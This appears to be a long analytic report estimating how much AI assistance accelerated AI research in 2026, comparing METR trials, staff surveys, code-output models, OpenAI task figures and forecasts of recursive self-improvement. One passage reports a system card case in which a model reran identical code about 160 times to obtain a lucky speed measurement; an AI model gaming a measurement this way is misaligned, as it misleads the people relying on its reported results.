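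METR regards the results as a probable lower bound on the speedup, because developers kept the tasks that gain most from AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI can finish in two hours but that take 20 hours by hand. Other developers did not join at all, and METR made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The time measurements had also become unreliable, because developers who use agents often do something else while the agent works.

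METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. A trial that assigned each developer to work with or without AI on all tasks would prevent them from choosing between tasks, but the keenest AI users would be even less willing to take part.

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of unwilling participants. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. They cover only the tasks people chose to give to the agent,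 not the rest of their work.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effects on the speed and value of their work separately. The respondents included 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and most of the rest were academics, doctoral students, founders or managers. METR asked one question about how much faster AI made their work and three about how much more valuable it made what they produced. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. In the example with documents and pull requests, a threefold speedup on current tasks corresponded to only a 2.2-fold gain in value, so the choice of tasks explains some of this gap but probably not all of it.

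On a question about value, the median respondent gave 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

For one question about value, respondents estimated how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves working without AI the team would need to hire. The second number should be larger, but the answers did not clearly differ. Respondents may not be able to tell these kinds of uplift apart even when a survey defines them carefully.

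The sample was also far from random, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It recommends that AI companies put such questions to managers or people who study productivity rather than to the researchers themselves.

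### Inferring uplift from code

Kwa tried in July 2026 to do without anyone's opinion of their own productivity, starting from Anthropic's report that code output per contributor had risen eightfold. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and code output has grown by a factor M while other work is no faster, then

labor uplift = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83, as in the invented week. This β is roughly the median of the values that people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift depends heavily on β, and would be 1.9 with β = 0.3 and 4.3 with β = 0.7 (own calculations). Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI.

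The formula is the Cobb-Douglas case, and one might expect the result to change if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. It hardly does:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

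If code substitutes poorly for other work, researchers spend the time they save on coding on something else, so they produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. If code substitutes well, they spend most of the week coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out in the estimate of the overall speedup, but only by coincidence, because the amount of code has grown by a factor near e², or 7.4. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, so the eightfold increase rules out that case.

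All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write more lines for the same function. In the 2025 trial, developers' completed pull requests were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In another version of Kwa's model, where AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, the uplift is 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction for length and 1.8 to 2.1 with it.

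The timing of the increase limits how much of it can be explained by longer code. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Even if the first increase was all padding, the later 3.2-fold growth would imply an uplift of 1.8 (own calculation), provided that AI-written code did not become more padded in the meantime.

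Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check, which they would not have done by hand. The model allows for some loss of value as code becomes more plentiful, but it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. Researchers may instead write more code than is useful because writing it with AI is fun.

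Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, for the effect of coding agents alone. If AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic formula gives 3.2 instead of 2.8. Nate Rush, a colleague, objects that Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The uplift would then be 1.6 (own calculation), almost exactly Greenblatt's guess from April. So Kwa and Greenblatt's disagreement could be about how much of the new code is useful, which Anthropic could check by having people review a sample.

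### What OpenAI's task figures measure

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

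A completion rate is not an uplift, because it leaves out the time that people spend on delegation and on failures. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, that writing the instructions and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and that the researcher does the task personally whenever the agent fails. With a completion rate of 46%, the average task then takes

20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes

of the researcher's time, so such tasks go 1.5 times as fast as before. At the March rate of 23% they go 1.1 times as fast, and at 79% they go 3.1 times as fast. If these tasks make up half of the researcher's work, a rate of 46% speeds up the whole week by a factor of only 1.2 (own calculations).

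The example probably understates the gain in one respect, since an agent that cannot finish a task alone may need only a hint. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the completion rate can stay the same while the uplift rises.

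According to the September report, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor by mid-August, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. But agent hours include failed and repeated attempts, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

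Counting experiments can be misleading, just as counting lines of code can. Anthropic's system card describes a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. At the end of the job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

OpenAI's spending is harder to inflate. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the time of the November report. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, then $2,400 of AI pays for itself once it adds 60% to the value of the researcher's work (own calculation with an assumed salary). This suggests an uplift of at least 1.6 if researchers are worth what they cost. The threshold would be lower if researchers are worth more than they cost, or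 if running the models costs OpenAI much less than it charges. The company may also be willing to lose money on its agents for now to learn how to automate research.

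## Required and estimated speedups compared

In the central case, where compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.39-fold a year, algorithms must improve 1.96 times as fast as they did before AI assistance mattered. Few published estimates use that measure. METR's results for Anthropic are overall speedups, and most surveys and trials measure something closer to labor uplift.

### Converting an overall speedup

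Suppose capabilities improve S times as fast as before while training compute still grows at its old log rate c. Effective compute then grows at S × (c + a), where a is the baseline log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Training compute supplies c of this, and algorithms have to supply the rest:

m × a = S × (c + a) − c.

Dividing by a gives the algorithmic multiplier:

m = S + (S − 1) × c/a.

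The second term is included because training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must also provide the share of the acceleration that compute would have contributed.

With fourfold compute growth and threefold algorithmic progress, c/a is 1.26. METR's main estimate of 1.9 becomes 1.9 + 0.9 × 1.26 = 3.0, well above the required 1.96. The estimate of 1.4, which includes models from all developers, becomes 1.9, just below the requirement (own calculations).

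On the flat-spending path, setting m equal to the required multiplier gives the break-even overall speedup of 1.43 calculated earlier. With a sixfold baseline for algorithms, the break-even speedup is 1.33, which METR's lower estimate of 1.4 exceeds. On the industry-pace path, the break-even speedup is 1.24, or 1.19 with the sixfold baseline (own calculations).

The conversion assumes that Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year throughout. Anthropic redacted the relevant data, but its disclosure about the size of its 2026 models suggests slower growth. If compute grew only 1.7-fold in the year when capabilities improved 1.9 times as fast, the multiplier was 3.8. Much of the slowdown would then already have happened, and faster research would have more than offset it. If compute also grew 1.7-fold a year in the earlier period, the multiplier is 2.3, but the requirement is only 1.18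 (own calculations).

### The estimates on one scale

A labor uplift becomes an algorithmic multiplier through Redwood Research's exponent, as uplift^0.55, provided that experiment compute is on its old trend.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an analysis for the AI Futures Project, take this to mean that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold, or about 2^0.8. Tadepalli attributes only 44% of the acceleration to AI labor and another 36% to extra experiments. A doubled overall pace corresponds to a multiplier of 3.26, so AI labor without the extra experiments would have produced a multiplier of 3.26^0.44, or 1.7 (own calculation).

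Mowshowitz cites another Anthropic figure, a speedup of at least 1.5, from the late September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The table lists it as an overall speedup.

| Estimate | What it measures | Published value | Algorithmic multiplier | At least 1.96? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | Overall speedup | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 3.0 (2.1 to 5.1) | Yes |
| METR, all developers included | Overall speedup | 1.4 | 1.9 | Just short |
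| METR, overall judgment | Overall speedup | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 3.3 (1.7 to 5.5) | Probably |
| Lifland and colleagues | Overall speedup due to AI | 1.7 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Tadepalli | AI labor without extra experiments | 44% of the acceleration | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Overall speedup | at least 1.5 | at least 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Self-reported speed | 12 | 3.9, or 2.4 corrected | Yes |
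| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 4 | 2.1, or 1.7 corrected | Only uncorrected |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Labor uplift from coding agents | 2.5 | 1.7 | No |
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | Labor uplift | 1.55 | 1.3 | No |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Value of technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 | 1.2 to 1.5 | No |
| METR's second trial | Speed on assigned tasks (probable lower bound) | 1.04 to 1.22 | 1.0 to 1.1 | No |

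(The last two columns are own calculations with a threefold baseline. "Corrected" allows for people thinking of the tasks they do now rather than the ones they did before AI.)

Most of the estimates that pass are from September or later, and most of those that fail are from July or earlier. The tools improved a lot in between, so the two groups conflict less than they appear to in the table. Among the direct estimates of uplift, only the October poll is as recent as METR's assessment, and METR gave that poll little weight.

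If the baseline were faster, with algorithms already improving sixfold a year, the required multiplier would fall to 1.59 and the required labor uplift to 2.3, which is below Kwa's estimate (own calculation). But if Tadepalli is right, AI labor at Anthropic falls somewhat short of the starting requirement, even though the company's models improve twice as fast.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

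Cotra's estimate of labor uplift is much higher than most in the table. Cotra infers that a doubled overall pace requires an uplift of 4 to 9 on the first day. Ideas then get harder to find while hiring grows no faster than it used to, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift must be around 10, though substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff reported a similar uplift of 12.

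The Jones model gives a rough check on Cotra's figure. With a multiplier of 2.5, a return to research of 1.25 and equal weights for labor and experiments, the required uplift starts at 6.25 and passes 10 after about two months. If the multiplier had been 2.5 for a whole year, the uplift would have to be almost 90 by now (own calculations), and nobody reports anything close to that. Cotra's figure fits best if the speedup reached its full size only recently. Otherwise, extra experiments must account for much of the speedup, or ideas get harder to find more slowly than the model assumes.

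Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces their successors. The naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes the pattern as a twofold speedup this year, then fourfold, then eightfold. Linch adds that even if the doubling was a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations reach superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029.

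While compute stays on trend, overall speedups of 2, 4 and 8 require labor uplifts of about 9, 42 and 170, even if ideas don't get harder to find (own calculations). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. The finding is also weak evidence about a company whose supply of chips has nearly stopped growing.

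### The case for skepticism

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects very fast progress but no intelligence explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns, the growing resources needed to keep up the current pace, and the difference between benchmarks and real research. His claim that progress showed no signs of acceleration dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment, and no longer holds for Anthropic.

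His estimate relies on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, who multiply three quantities:

- the return to research effort, which they set at 1
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by one, about 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself without growth in compute or staff if the product exceeds one. This requires each point to raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

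To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. This gives 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is too high and note that labor is only part of research effort. Applying Redwood Research's labor exponent lowers the gain to just under 5% per point, about a third of the threshold. Naam's factor of 5 to 10 would follow from a labor uplift of 2.4 to 1.6, which is almost exactly the range between Kwa's estimate and Redwood Research's (own calculations). So Naam and Cotra disagree largely about how much AI has already raised researchers' productivity.

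A full offset doesn't need a loop that strong, because compute still grows a little. In the same model, AI has to add about 9% to research effort per point if staff keeps tripling every year, or 12% if hiring stops (own calculation for the flat-spending path, with Redwood Research's exponents). The average gain since early 2025 is about half the 9% figure. But the gain per point is probably rising, as Cunningham and colleagues also think, so an average over more than a year understates what the newest models add.

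*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses records of real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's time horizon from the capability scores of the best models gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times the horizon Naam estimates from OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times his estimate from Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes (own calculation). When the same models are used on both sides of the comparison, the ratios are still 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

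Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Agents can also save researchers time on tasks the agents cannot finish alone, so his comparison is weak evidence about the current uplift. It is stronger evidence against forecasts in which AI soon does the research without people, because those forecasts often rely on the benchmarks whose results differ so much from the companies' own records.

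Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, also find that AI is far from running research alone. About 60 AI researchers wrote the 45 tasks in this Scale Labs benchmark, which cover ten areas, from choosing training data to making finished models run faster. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and an agent's result is the share of the gap between them that it closes. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averages 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averages 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averages more than 6.2%. That figure may be low partly because of the scoring, since no agent can get near the best possible score if it is set at zero loss. Still, better pretraining is a large part of what a developer short of compute would need.

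Cunningham and colleagues also explain that a real acceleration could stall because AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI helps with only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before. On the flat-spending path, a twofold gain makes up for about eight months of lost compute growth (own calculation). Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

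Their most pessimistic illustration is a formula in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms achieve nothing until compute catches up. If compute then grows 1.39-fold a year, capability grows 1.93-fold, however fast the research goes, and no algorithmic multiplier can offset the slowdown (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme case. They point out that past algorithms may depend on scale because developers had ever larger runs to design them for, in which case developers with flat compute might look for, and find, different ones. The gains that Patel and Han measured at constant compute also count against the extreme version.

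### Forecasts for fuller automation

The required speedup looks modest compared with what might happen if AI takes over research completely. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With constant compute, they expect software to improve initially 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Their figures combine surveys of researchers, a list of specific things such AI could do and a Cobb-Douglas calculation.

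This speedup is already an algorithmic multiplier, so it needs no conversion. At the median, models on the flat-spending path would improve 3.7 times as fast as on the old trend. At the low end, a speedup of 2, they would improve almost exactly as fast as before (own calculations). Nearly the whole range is therefore enough for a full offset at the start. Davidson and Houlden also guess that algorithms could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching fundamental limits. A full offset requires them to become 8.6 times as efficient each year, so even the lower estimate would allow about six years of full offset (own calculation).

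Lifland and colleagues now expect AI of roughly this kind in 2027. Their milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. As recently as August, the most optimistic of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They use several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
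|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The second method may be the most relevant to a slowdown, because research taste (the ability to choose experiments worth running) matters most when experiments are scarce.

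These results are not independent of the estimates in the earlier table. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change, and the last method depends on the same staff polls. The first method also rests on a model that had just failed a test. Even in its most aggressive version, a speedup of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues, who published quickly, warn of possible errors and have not settled on why the model was wrong. Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

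Older forecasts were more cautious. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) surveyed eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. Assuming AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought an acceleration was most likely to come from post-training and unlikely to come from faster growth in physical compute.

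A threefold acceleration would mean an algorithmic multiplier of 5.5, almost three times the requirement (own calculation). Someone can therefore doubt that AI research will accelerate threefold and still expect a full offset. The question also requires two full years at that pace before 2029, so the period has to start by the beginning of 2027. METR's latest judgment, that the pace is about twofold with threefold not ruled out, is compatible with either answer. The survey was a small pilot, and its participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

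### How fast the uplift is growing

With Redwood Research's exponents, the uplift must grow 11-fold a year on the flat-spending path and 3.9-fold a year on the industry-pace path for the offset to last. With the more favorable assumptions of a return of 2 and a larger labor share, it must grow 3.7-fold and 2.1-fold a year, respectively.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, 4 to 12 | April to October 2026 | 9-fold |
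| The same polls, corrected for choice of tasks | April to October 2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Overall speedup due to AI, 1.2 to 1.7 | May to November 2026 | 8-fold |
| Anthropic's code output, with Kwa's formula | late 2025 to mid-2026 | 3.2-fold |
| METR survey of technical workers | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5-fold |

(These are own calculations. The speedups in the third row are the ones that Lifland and colleagues use to filter their model, converted to labor uplifts of 2.0 and 5.6.)

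None of these rates reaches 11-fold. The two highest would be enough on the industry-pace path, but the two around threefold would be enough on that path only with the favorable assumptions. The rates are rough at best because the periods are short and the April and October polls asked different questions.

They probably also overstate how fast the uplift would grow during a slowdown. Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, whereas a full offset would only keep models improving at the old pace. If the uplift depends on how capable the models are, its log growth rate would also fall by a factor of 1.9. Growth of ninefold a year would become 3.2-fold, and growth of 3.3-fold would become 1.9-fold (own calculations). Both are too slow for a lasting offset on the flat-spending path, even under the favorable assumptions. The main exception would be if each gain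 in capability added more uplift than the last. Lifland and colleagues think this has been happening recently and extrapolate the trend.

### How the date changes the comparison

If spending on compute went flat today, Anthropic would start with a multiplier of about 3.0, well above 1.96. Without further gains in uplift, the multiplier would fall below 1.96 after about three months and below one after 13 or 14 months (own calculation). This calculation uses the Jones model with Redwood Research's exponents, a return of 1.25 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year.

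If growth in computing power slowed in 2029, AI would have more than two years to improve first. If AI can do all the research by then, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the relevant multiplier is closer to Davidson and Houlden's 8 than to today's 3. After two years at double the old pace, the developer would also be two years ahead of the old trend. With flat spending, it would lose about five months of progress a year if algorithms went back to improving threefold a year, so the lead would last almost five years (own calculation). Even threefold progress would be harder to maintain by then, because the developer would have found the easier improvements sooner.

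On the gradual path, the required multiplier in 2028 is only 1.19, which corresponds to a labor uplift of 1.4. Nearly every estimate in the comparison table already exceeds this, including Redwood Research's cautious guess from April. But by the end of 2032, the required uplift is several times larger than any estimate so far.
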